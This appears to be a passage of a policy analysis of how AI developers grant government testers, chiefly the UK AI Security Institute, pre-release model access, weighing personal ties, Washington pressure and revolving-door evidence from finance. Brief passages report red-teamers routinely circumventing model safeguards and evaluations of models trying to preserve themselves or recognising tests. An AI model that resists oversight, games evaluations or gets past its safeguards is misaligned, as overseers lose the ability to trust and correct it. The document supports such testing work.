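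The timing of the White House's request is also unclear. If it came after 1 September, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before anyone asked it to leave out the British, perhaps because it expected the objection. Either way, Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to be careful because it had just been through the export controls. This seems to explain the difference between the two companies better than their friendships with the testers do.

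Neither company commented on the report. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter that it had lacked access to Anthropic's model, so the evidence for the gap does not come only from anonymous officials. Some members of Parliament were also struggling to meet the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a response. The complaint concerned an inquiry into AI and jobs, not access to models.

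The request may have affected more models than Mythos 5.1. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The ITPro article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated Anthropic's release as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. But all three models were already public when Politico's story appeared, and neither company had confirmed to ITPro whether the institute had early access to them.

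### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

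The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced in London that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The arrangement, as reported, allows the developers to share models but does not require them to. It is unclear whether the White House gave up its priority access or only promised to move faster.

Ministers have received the credit for keeping Britain's access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep the access, and that he had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph. Narayan also credited the recent King Charles summit on AI, which brought ministers and technology executives together. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, but it is not known whether they discussed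 the institute.

Ministers like to take credit and would probably not mention a helpful official or engineer. Diplomacy is still a plausible explanation, because the interruption came from a White House request, which a tester's friend at Anthropic could not have withdrawn. The administration may also have been changing its mind for its own reasons. It had just signed the Accord with developers, and on 9 October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. British lobbying may have succeeded partly because of its timing.

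Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution was sensible, since the administration had reversed itself within weeks and could do so again.

### What the personal ties could not do

Britain was well connected at Anthropic that September, but the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Rishi Sunak, Liam Booth-Smith and Matt Clifford had all taken roles at the company since the 2023 talks. Their ties were to British politics more than to the testers, but they should have been enough to get a reply from the company.

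Jade Leung's case is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Access stopped while she was still in her technical and advisory posts and returned about two weeks after she left them. However, her old employer was OpenAI, and she could still have helped from her new government posts. The change of director in August did not remove a personal tie, since neither director came from a developer.

Some evidence suggests that the institute's working relationship with Anthropic survived. On 23 October they published separate analyses of the July incident, timed to appear together. Anthropic examined transcripts from all nine of the runs that went wrong, which it presumably got from the institute if its 2023 promise to keep no logs of the institute's tests still applied. Such cooperation takes some trust, especially over an embarrassing failure. But the cooperation concerned a model released in June,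 so it does not show that staff on either side helped reopen access to new ones.

Personal ties may still help where a developer doubts a tester's competence or discretion. But Anthropic had already let the institute test Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking, so such doubts probably did not prevent access in September. The obstacle was what the US government might do to Anthropic. A British statute might only have left the company facing opposite demands from two governments.

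### The November releases

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. These were the two companies' first flagship releases after Narayan's announcement, so a British pre-release test of either would be good evidence that access had really been restored. Neither the institute nor the developers are known to have announced such a test.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through recently expanded programmes. The invitation concerns users, not government testers, though it sounds more open than September's "set of US organisations". Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, and devotes a section to METR's findings on the model's capabilities,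 so at least one outside evaluator examined Mythos 5.2. But METR has its own arrangement with Anthropic, so its findings are not evidence that the company restored British access.

The lack of an announcement does not show that the developers refused, because the institute often keeps its tests quiet and could have tested both models. In January a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. The government made an exception for Astra in September, when it wanted to show that the institute was still getting models. It had a similar reason to mention a successful test in November, so its silence is slight evidence that there wasn't one.

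## Whether access followed personal ties across model releases

If personal ties helped governments get unreleased models, a developer should have shared models earlier or more often once its former employees were working as government testers. The table compares the best-known releases with the careers of three senior testers: Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving at the UK institute, and Paul Christiano at the US center. Other staff may have had ties that nobody has reported, so "none known" is only weak evidence that there were no ties.

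| Release | Developer | Government access before release | Evidence | Senior testers who had worked there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, early 2024 | Google DeepMind | UK | Three anonymous sources | None known; Irving arrived in April |
| Claude 3, March 2024 | Anthropic | Reportedly none | Press report, disputed | None known |
| Next models, as of April 2024 | OpenAI | Reportedly none yet | Press report, disputed | Leung; Irving from that month |
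| Next models, as of April 2024 | Meta | Reportedly none yet | Press report; Meta objected openly | None known |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Anthropic | UK and US | Official report | None known |
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | UK and US | Official report | Leung, Irving, Christiano |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google DeepMind | UK, but only after the first public version | Company statement | Irving |
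| Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta | None mentioned | Outside comparison | None known |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | Unclear | Company named no testers | None known |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | UK and US | Company and government accounts | Leung, Irving |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Anthropic | UK | Outside comparison | None known |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Google DeepMind | UK | Premise of a parliamentary question | Irving |
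| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | xAI | Unclear | Company named no testers | None known |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | UK; start date unpublished | Institute's own results | None known |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Meta | None mentioned in the summary | Company safety report | None known |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic | Not the UK | Press report citing unnamed people | None known |
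| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | UK | Government statement | Leung |

### The dispute of April 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that Google DeepMind was the only developer to have given the UK institute a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not done so, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Asked about this, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at other developers worried that testing could leak their trade secrets or delay a release.

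A participant in an online discussion soon reported that people at the UK institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the Politico story very wrong. They reportedly said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models, and that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to say more.

Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. The reply is weaker evidence because it came second-hand and did not identify a model. It could still be partly right, because Politico's sources were describing OpenAI and Meta models that were about to come out, and access could have begun a week later or already begun without their knowledge. The claim about Claude 3 is firmer, since Clark had a chance to deny it and instead talked about how hard such testing was.

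The AI Security Institute's own publications don't settle the question. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered models already open to the public. It later mentioned "several pre-deployment tests" without naming the models. TIME reported that the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before launch. TIME named Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, none of which is an OpenAI or Anthropic model released before the Politico story.

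Neither account supports the idea that access followed personal ties. Leung had left OpenAI for the institute about six months earlier, yet OpenAI was one of the companies reportedly holding back. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini Ultra before Irving started work at the institute. He was presumably being recruited that winter, so some contact is possible, but the company was not doing a favour for a former colleague already in the job. If Politico was right, the pattern was the opposite of what ties would predict. According to the anonymous reply, several companies were sharing, in which case ties made no visible difference.

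### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's next disputed release came when Irving was the institute's chief scientist. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, labelling it "experimental". It published nothing about safety testing that day, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Within days Google had extended the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, but it did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested this one.

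On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where companies pledged to report their safety tests publicly and to explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The reply did not say when these checks took place, but Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

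The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what counts as a release. In April, Google's head of product for Gemini had said that an experimental version was a way to collect feedback before the real launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight developers, describes a test that Google counted as "pre-deployment". Outsiders used a preview version from May, with the safety filters off, for three to five weeks. By that definition, the UK institute may well have tested the model before its final launch. The parliamentarians wanted companies to date a release from the day the public can use the model. Their definition is better for this purpose because someone planning a cyberattack could use the experimental version in March as easily as the finished one in June.

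The British government didn't take up the accusation. In July, a minister had told Parliament that the government expected all signatories to stand by the Seoul commitments (Clark, 2025, *Google*).

Google apparently went back to sharing early with its next big model, Gemini 3. In January 2026, a member of Parliament referred to the institute's pre-release access as a known fact, and Narayan, the AI minister, did not correct the statement. Google had shared one model before Irving arrived, shared the next one late while he was chief scientist, and apparently shared the one after that on time, so his presence can't explain either change. Embarrassment might explain the return to early sharing, since Gemini 3 came out less than three months after the open letter.

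### Anthropic, from Claude 3 to Mythos

Anthropic's change of practice is the best evidence in the table that access followed personal ties. Claude 3 came out in March 2024, reportedly without a government test. Irving, who had worked with Anthropic's chief executive at OpenAI, joined the institute in April. By October both governments were testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

In those seven months, the US center had also signed its memorandum with Anthropic, in August, and the UK institute had become much better at testing. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes results that a company would value even from testers it had no personal ties to. The British testers ran 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of which they had developed privately, and the model solved 36 percent of those at the "apprentice" level, compared with 29 percent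 for the best comparison model. The Americans used 40 public challenges. Both teams could usually get past the version of the safeguards they were given, and they told Anthropic what they had found before the public could use the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published six days after the announcement, reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts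 and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The institute didn't say when it got the model. Six days is a short time for that much testing, so the work may have started before the announcement, but the testers could also have run many attempts at once. Anthropic chose Britain over every other foreign government, although none of the institute's senior staff were known to have worked for Anthropic. Irving's old acquaintance with Amodei could have helped. So could the institute's position as one of the largest bodies of its kind and the three years it had spent building cyber tests.

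### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the US center in May 2026. There is no public record of either company having ties comparable to OpenAI's. Leung, Irving and Christiano all came from other companies, and the center's director at the time, Chris Fall, came from a research nonprofit. Microsoft is so large that somebody at the center has probably worked there. The founders of xAI included former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, who may have known Irving or Christiano. But any such acquaintance would have predated xAI's founding in 2023, so it doesn't explain why the company signed three years later.

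Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreements to growing concern among officials in Washington about how Mythos and similar models could help hackers.

Microsoft gave its own reasons in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also announced an agreement with the UK institute. The company argued that testing for national security risks needs expertise "uniquely held" by the US center, the UK institute and the agencies they work with, and that good tests build public trust. The UK agreement covers research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations.

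xAI may have been sharing models with a government before it signed anything. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported that outside evaluators had tested an early version for dangerous answers and for deception, but it did not name them. A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked what the British government knew about the institute's assessment of Grok. Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, refused to say which models the institute was testing.

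Meta has been the company most openly reluctant to give pre-release access. In 2024 its spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't meet burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction. Clegg had been Britain's deputy prime minister, but his strong ties to British politics did not produce access either.

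Two years later Meta was using outside testers. According to the summary of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Apollo Research found that the model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The summary mentions no government tester. This is consistent with the idea that companies without former staff at the institutes share less, but Meta's own explanation was about jurisdiction.

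### What the rival explanations predict

One article, published by the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, does argue that the UK institute's recruitment from DeepMind and other leading developers "helped build trust with companies". Its author, a Google-funded fellow, gave no example of a model that a developer shared for this reason. Such trust might improve a test without determining whether it takes place, and a table of releases would not show that improvement.

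The same comparison can test the other explanations, because they predict different things.

If developers share models to get free expert testing, access should grow as the testers become more skilled, regardless of where they used to work. This explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and 2025. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro badly, because Google would have learned more from a test before 25 March, when it could still fix problems before they reached users.

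If developers give governments access for their national security knowledge, they should turn to them mainly for tests involving weapons and hacking. The joint test of o1 fits this explanation. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the civilian cyber defence agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the American testers, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Private evaluators would struggle to assemble that group. But when Anthropic gave the UK institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testers studied whether the model tried to preserve itself or noticed that it was being tested. Apollo examined similar behaviour without any state secrets, so Anthropic must have had some other reason for giving the institute access.

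A company that shares models to improve its reputation would likely publicize it. OpenAI and Anthropic name their government testers, but Google left its testers' names out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, and xAI has not named its own. Reputation therefore explains little of why Google and xAI shared their models, unless they wanted to impress only the governments themselves.

If companies gave access to avoid regulation, access should rise when a law looks likely and fall when it doesn't. UKTN (2023) reported during the Bletchley summit that the Labour Party would make independent testing compulsory if it won power. Labour won in July 2024, and the joint tests followed that autumn. In February 2025 the press reported that the government had delayed its plans, and the next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without an early test. This timing fits the explanation, but OpenAI and Anthropic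 gave their deepest access in summer 2025, when a British law seemed no closer.

Companies may have favoured the government nearest their headquarters. This would explain why London-based Google DeepMind shared first in Britain and why Meta preferred the Americans. It doesn't explain why Google was late with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or why a San Francisco company gave Mythos Preview to testers in London. It is also unclear which government counts as Google DeepMind's own. Under the Seoul pledge, companies were supposed to share details too sensitive to publish with their home governments, and Fortune took Google's to be the US government.

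If pressure from Washington determined access, access would change suddenly with American politics, regardless of companies' personal ties. This explanation accounts well for the agreements of May 2026 and for Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 with Britain that September. The refusal is somewhat ambiguous evidence, though. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company had also paused some outside cyber tests after the July incident. Pressure from Washington also does little to explain why Anthropic shared so much with the British in 2025, when nobody had reported any such pressure.

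No single explanation covers every release. Useful testing and government knowledge best explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing models, and American pressure best explains the abrupt changes of 2026. Personal ties explain the overall pattern less well than either, because access to Google's models changed while Irving stayed in the same role, and Microsoft and xAI signed agreements without any comparable tie on record.

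The length of the tests supports the same conclusion. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, xAI reported giving an outside tester more than five weeks of access and a version without safety training. The longest continuous access before release was three to five weeks at Google and two to three weeks at OpenAI, the company with the best-documented ties to the UK institute. The companies reported these figures themselves and included private testers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much access governments got. xAI's answer is also hard to check because the company did not name the tester.

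### Few cases and hidden refusals

The table's 17 rows cover only five developers, and decisions by the same company are not independent. After OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US center in 2024, access to their later models mostly followed from existing arrangements. That leaves perhaps half a dozen real decisions to compare. One wrong entry could change the pattern, and several entries depend on anonymous sources.

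Secrecy makes it likely that this record misses both successful tests and refusals. The British government has stayed silent, so a model marked "none mentioned" may have been tested successfully. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 because people familiar with the matter spoke to the Financial Times. If a company quietly turned down the institute in 2024, the refusal may never have leaked.

More rows would also not separate the effect of personal ties from the effect of a company's concern about AI risk. Leung and Irving left for government because they cared about the risks of AI, and they had worked at companies that employed people with such concerns. Those companies were also more likely to want outside tests. Companies with former employees in government would therefore be more likely to give early access even if personal ties had no effect.

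A fair test of whether ties affected access would need a developer that cares about safety but has no connection to the testers. Anthropic comes closest, and it gave the UK institute about as much access in 2025 as OpenAI did. But Anthropic does not fully qualify, because several of its founders had worked at OpenAI, some alongside Irving.

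## What dependence on goodwill does to the testers

A government tester who needs a developer's permission to test a model has a reason not to upset that developer, even if their staff have never worked together and the developer makes no threats. The tester only has to want access to the next model and know that the company can refuse.

### How testers can soften without being asked

Suppose a tester finds that a new model will help with a dangerous experiment after a few hours of attacks. A blunt public report might make customers more careful with that model. But if the company takes offence and shares nothing the following year, the tester loses access to later models, including more dangerous ones. A tester who cares only about public safety could reasonably write a milder report, so hiring honest people doesn't solve the problem.

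Testers who depend on a company's goodwill can start softening their work before the test. If they expect a refusal, they may never ask for an extra week or a version without safeguards, which leaves no refusal for anyone to discover. When they write up the results, they can describe a weakness in gentler terms, report it only to the company, or wait to publish until after the launch, when the finding is less awkward.

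The best-documented example is from 2023, when British officials dropped a request for model weights. They had other reasons to drop it, but TIME reported that they also thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the developers than to antagonise them and risk losing access. Officials who regret asking will probably ask for less next time.

Geoffrey Irving, then the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with developers, and that this was "hard to avoid" in "a purely voluntary regime". But he was prepared to ask for the weights again, so he apparently didn't think good relations ruled out awkward requests.

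It is harder to tell whether dependence affects what the institute publishes. TIME reported that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute still kept much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

Some of this secrecy is plainly justified. The newspaper described the institute's red team getting a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, and agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Publishing the name would have shown readers which product to attack, but withholding it also spared the company bad publicity. When secrecy serves both safety and tact, an outsider can't tell which was the reason for it.

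There is no public evidence that a tester has weakened a finding to please a developer, but that is only mildly reassuring, because this would leave little trace. The US center stopped publishing its research in 2026 because the White House ordered it to, and not, as far as anyone knows, to keep developers happy.

The rest of the government can add to the pressure. TIME pointed out that British ministers had a reason not to antagonise the companies' leaders, who could expand or withdraw an industry that ministers hoped would help a struggling economy. The British government's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic combines economic aims with testing. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), from ACOBA, the committee that then vetted the jobs ministers took after leaving office, describes the memorandum as a non-binding partnership. The agreement covers the use of Anthropic's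 Claude models in public services, support for British start-ups, and research and evaluation with the UK institute. The science ministry, then the institute's parent, led the agreement. The institute's testers could feel pressure to be tactful even if Anthropic would never withhold a model over a harsh report.

### Access, old colleagues and future jobs

Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that closeness to the companies could weaken the institutes' oversight, especially where that oversight rests on voluntary commitments devised by the companies. "Closeness" can mean that testers depend on a developer for access, sympathise with former colleagues, or hope for a job. These are separate problems, and a legal right of access would only partly solve the first.

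Depending on companies for access affects the whole institute. Xander Davies, who joined without having worked for a developer, needs the companies' cooperation as much as any former employee does. A law guaranteeing access would remove the largest part of this problem, because a company could no longer lawfully punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. But the company could still answer questions slowly and share only what the law required, and ministers would still want its investment.

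Individual testers may sympathize with a company because of a shared past. A tester who spent years on its safety team may assume that former colleagues have already thought of the obvious dangers, or may give them the benefit of the doubt over a strange result. A shared past can also make a tester more suspicious. Irving and Jade Leung both went into government partly because they didn't think the companies should be left to manage the risks alone. A legal right of access would not change these feelings.

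Hope of a future job also affects individual testers, including young researchers who have never worked for a developer. At present a tester has little to offer a company in return for a job, because a bad finding doesn't stop a release. The problem could get worse if Parliament or Congress passed a law letting testers delay a launch as well as examine the model, because a lenient tester could then save a company a great deal of money.

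### Shares, second jobs and lobbying bans

Ian Hogarth had the simplest of the known conflicts of interest. He sold a stake in Anthropic after becoming chair of the British taskforce in 2023. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of that year and, by the spring of 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth's shares would have risen less than the company's total value, because growing companies issue new shares, but he still gave up a great deal of money. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the newspaper.

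The sale removed Hogarth's financial interest in Anthropic. It couldn't remove any loyalty he might have felt towards people he had backed, and the institute still needed Anthropic's models.

When Rishi Sunak took a job with Anthropic after leaving office, ACOBA barred him from lobbying the British government for the company until two years after he stepped down as prime minister. He had already been out of office for 14 months, so about ten months of the ban remained. ACOBA also limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time in office.

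These conditions limit what a former official can do for a new employer, but they can't undo favours the official did earlier in the hope of being hired. The committee checked for this by reviewing Sunak's decisions, and found no decision specific to Anthropic. This kind of check suits a prime minister, whose main decisions are public or at least recorded, but it would work less well for a tester whose most important decision was how to word an unpublished finding.

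Clifford's case drew the most attention, although it did not involve a testing body. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it connected with AI. McDonald (2026), a letter from the science minister to the Commons science committee, describes what happened when Clifford took a job at Anthropic.

Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July. They decided he could keep both posts if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The interim permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, agreed these terms in August. His appointment by Anthropic became public on 2 September.

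Two days later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal, which means staying out of particular decisions. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, contrasts The Guardian's report that pressure from senior MPs forced him out with his own explanation that he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The accounts are compatible, since the pressure was itself a distraction.

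Clifford stayed on under stricter terms until 6 November to allow a handover. During that period, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the terms. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but also asked officials to look at how the department could better handle conflicts. The letter does not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, which was probably Onwurah's most useful question. She had already said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

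The department had approved the arrangement, but it lasted only four days once people outside government knew about it, which shows how little the official process settled. Recusal is also an awkward remedy when one company has an interest in so much of an agency's work, and it would be just as awkward for a senior tester who had to stay out of everything that affected one of three or four leading developers. The episode doesn't show whether anyone at the UK institute has gone easy on a developer.

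### What studies of financial regulators found

Nobody has made a comparable measurement of whether testers who used to work for AI developers test more gently. Researchers have better data on finance, where staff have moved between regulators and banks for decades, a pattern known as the revolving door.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to follow the careers of 34,064 people who had worked for American banking regulators between 1988 and 2013. They compared two views of why regulators move to industry. On the "quid pro quo" view, regulators earn industry jobs by being lenient, so few should leave for the private sector while their agency is cracking down on banks. On the "regulatory schooling" view, experience of strict and complicated enforcement makes regulators more valuable to employers, so during a crackdown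 more people should join the agencies to learn, and more should leave to profit from what they have learned.

To measure strictness, they counted the harshest formal actions in each state and year, such as orders to stop unsafe practices and suspensions of deposit insurance. When enforcement was heavier, more people joined the regulators and slightly more left. The estimated effect on joining was about six times the effect on leaving. This fits the schooling view better than the quid pro quo view.

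The authors called their own evidence "admittedly naïve". They had compared overall staff movements with overall enforcement, so an examiner could have gone easy on a particular bank without affecting the result. They also counted all moves to the private sector, not only those to banks the person had supervised.

American law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on business for a year after they leave, which makes them less useful to a new employer. The ban applies only to officials whose base pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so an official who hopes to move to industry has a reason to earn slightly less than that. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examines this incentive using payroll records covering 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021.

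At 33 agencies, unusually many employees had salaries just below the threshold for the ban. An estimated 49 percent of staff at these agencies were holding their pay down, giving up an average of $6,400 a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, provided a useful check because its staff were exempt from the ban until 2013. Salaries there began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Commission lawyers above the threshold, who now had less to gain from pleasing a future employer, then brought more enforcement actions.

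Both studies cover the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, so different agencies don't fully explain the difference between them. Lucca and colleagues looked at when people changed jobs, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at people still in government who wanted to keep the option of leaving open. The Kalmenovitz study is better evidence on softening, because softening happens before anyone leaves.

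Both could be right, because a regulator might be strict with most companies, which builds a reputation, and gentle with the one that is about to make a job offer. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found this pattern among credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved, but there was no sign that the same analysts inflated ratings for other companies.

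These studies are about where officials go next, but many of the institutes' senior staff came from industry. In *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026) studied moves in that direction by tracing the careers of 185 executives on the boards of 13 European banking supervisors between 2002 and 2019. Almost 40 percent had worked in finance. Appointing a former finance professional usually had no effect on the share prices of supervised banks. In 19 cases the new executive had once worked for a bank that the authority supervised, and that bank's shares rose briefly. Investors seem to have expected some benefit from the connection.

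The paper found little evidence that the banks benefited. Supervisors' backgrounds had no clear effect on how much capital banks held or how fast they grew, though the estimates were imprecise. The results also suggest that a shared past is hard to separate in practice from the prospect of a future job. Of 41 executives with a finance background who had left their boards by 2019, 23 returned to finance, but only one went back to the same bank.

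### How far these results apply to AI testers

All the banking regulators in these studies had legal powers over the companies they supervised, so a bank couldn't keep its examiner out because of a harsh report. The studies are therefore evidence only about the influence of old colleagues and future jobs, and not about the fear of losing access, which is the main difficulty for a voluntary tester.

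Even on those problems, the lesson may vary by job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) argues that the revolving door can help or harm market regulation, and that restrictions should depend on the agency someone leaves and the job they take.

The pull of a future job could be stronger in AI than in finance. Many of the UK institute's staff turned down offers worth millions, far more than the $6,400 a year that American officials gave up to protect their prospects. There are also few employers, so a tester who offends one leading developer loses a large share of the best jobs, while an examiner who offends one bank can apply to many others. But people who have already refused millions to work for the government are probably less tempted than most.

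Strictness may also be the best way for a red-teamer to impress a future employer. Developers employ people to break their models, and someone who does it quickly in public has shown the skill they want. If the schooling view applies anywhere in AI testing, it applies to red-teamers, who would be tempted to make a flaw sound worse than it is. The managers who decide what to publish don't have the same incentive, so their decisions deserve more scrutiny than the attacks.

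### The testers' record of criticism

The institutes can answer the suspicion that they are too frightened to criticise developers by pointing to findings they have made public. In joint tests in 2024, the British and American testers reported that the safeguards on a version of Claude could be "routinely circumvented", as TIME noted. Anthropic still gave both bodies deeper access the next year. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the UK institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. It also reported that Davies's team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

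This is good evidence that developers tolerate one kind of criticism. They expect skilled attackers to get past their safeguards, and they use the findings to improve them. A report that every model has gaps also puts no single company at much of a disadvantage. It would be more telling if the institute published a finding that a developer disputed, or said before a launch that a model wasn't ready. The institute is not known to have done either. But its founding paper put release decisions outside its job, so its silence may reflect its instructions more than timidity.

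Araujo and colleagues suggested that the institutes could protect their impartiality by being transparent and leaving regulation to other agencies. Leaving regulation to others lowers the stakes for the tester, but a regulator that relied on softened findings would be too lenient. Transparency looks more promising, and it doesn't require publishing anything dangerous. The institutes could state how long each test lasted, what access they asked for and did not get, and whether the developer requested changes to the report. Some private evaluators' contracts already set rules for what a company may redact.

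The other defence is that the government needs these people. Most experts on the most advanced models have worked for a developer, so a ban on hiring former employees would leave the institutes less able to find flaws. Restrictions on leaving also deter some recruits. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that extending the American ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent. Both effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down.

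The drawbacks would probably be greater in AI if the rule barred testers from joining any developer. Some describe working at the UK institute as a "tour of duty", and two years is a long time to be shut out of the leading companies in a field that changes this fast. A narrower rule would fit the evidence better, because the effects in the credit-rating and European studies appeared at the one company with which a person had a direct connection. The institutes could keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a time, and take testers off a company's models once they start discussing a job there. Other staff could do that work, although the institutes would lose some inside knowledge where it is most useful. Such a rule would not make the institutes less dependent on companies for access, because the replacement testers would need the same company's permission.

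## Replacing goodwill with a legal right of access

A law could require developers to hand over their models and punish those that refuse, so testers would no longer need a company's permission. The European Union has passed such a law. British governments have discussed binding rules without introducing a bill, and the United States briefly imposed a weaker duty to report. How much a legal right would add to goodwill depends heavily on its wording, especially on when the duty begins.

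### What a right would have to specify

Sunak's 2023 promise of "early or priority access" left most of the important questions open, and a vague law could do the same. A usable right would have to settle at least these points:

- Who may demand access. This could be a minister, a regulator or the testers themselves, with or without the help of outside experts.
- Which models the right covers. Lawmakers often choose a threshold based on the computing used in training, because a company can calculate that before anyone knows what the model can do.
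- When the duty begins. Access on launch day is worth much less than access four weeks earlier.
- How deep the access goes, from a remote connection to the model weights, and whether it includes versions without safeguards.
- How testers must protect what they learn, and whether the developer may keep a record of their tests.
- What a refusal costs the developer.
- Where the developer can appeal, and whether it must hand over the model while the appeal is going on.

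### The European power

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act creates a right of access to general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission, the EU's executive, may request access through its AI Office if the office has asked for documents and still can't tell whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger large enough to affect the Union as a whole. The office must first consult a board of national representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

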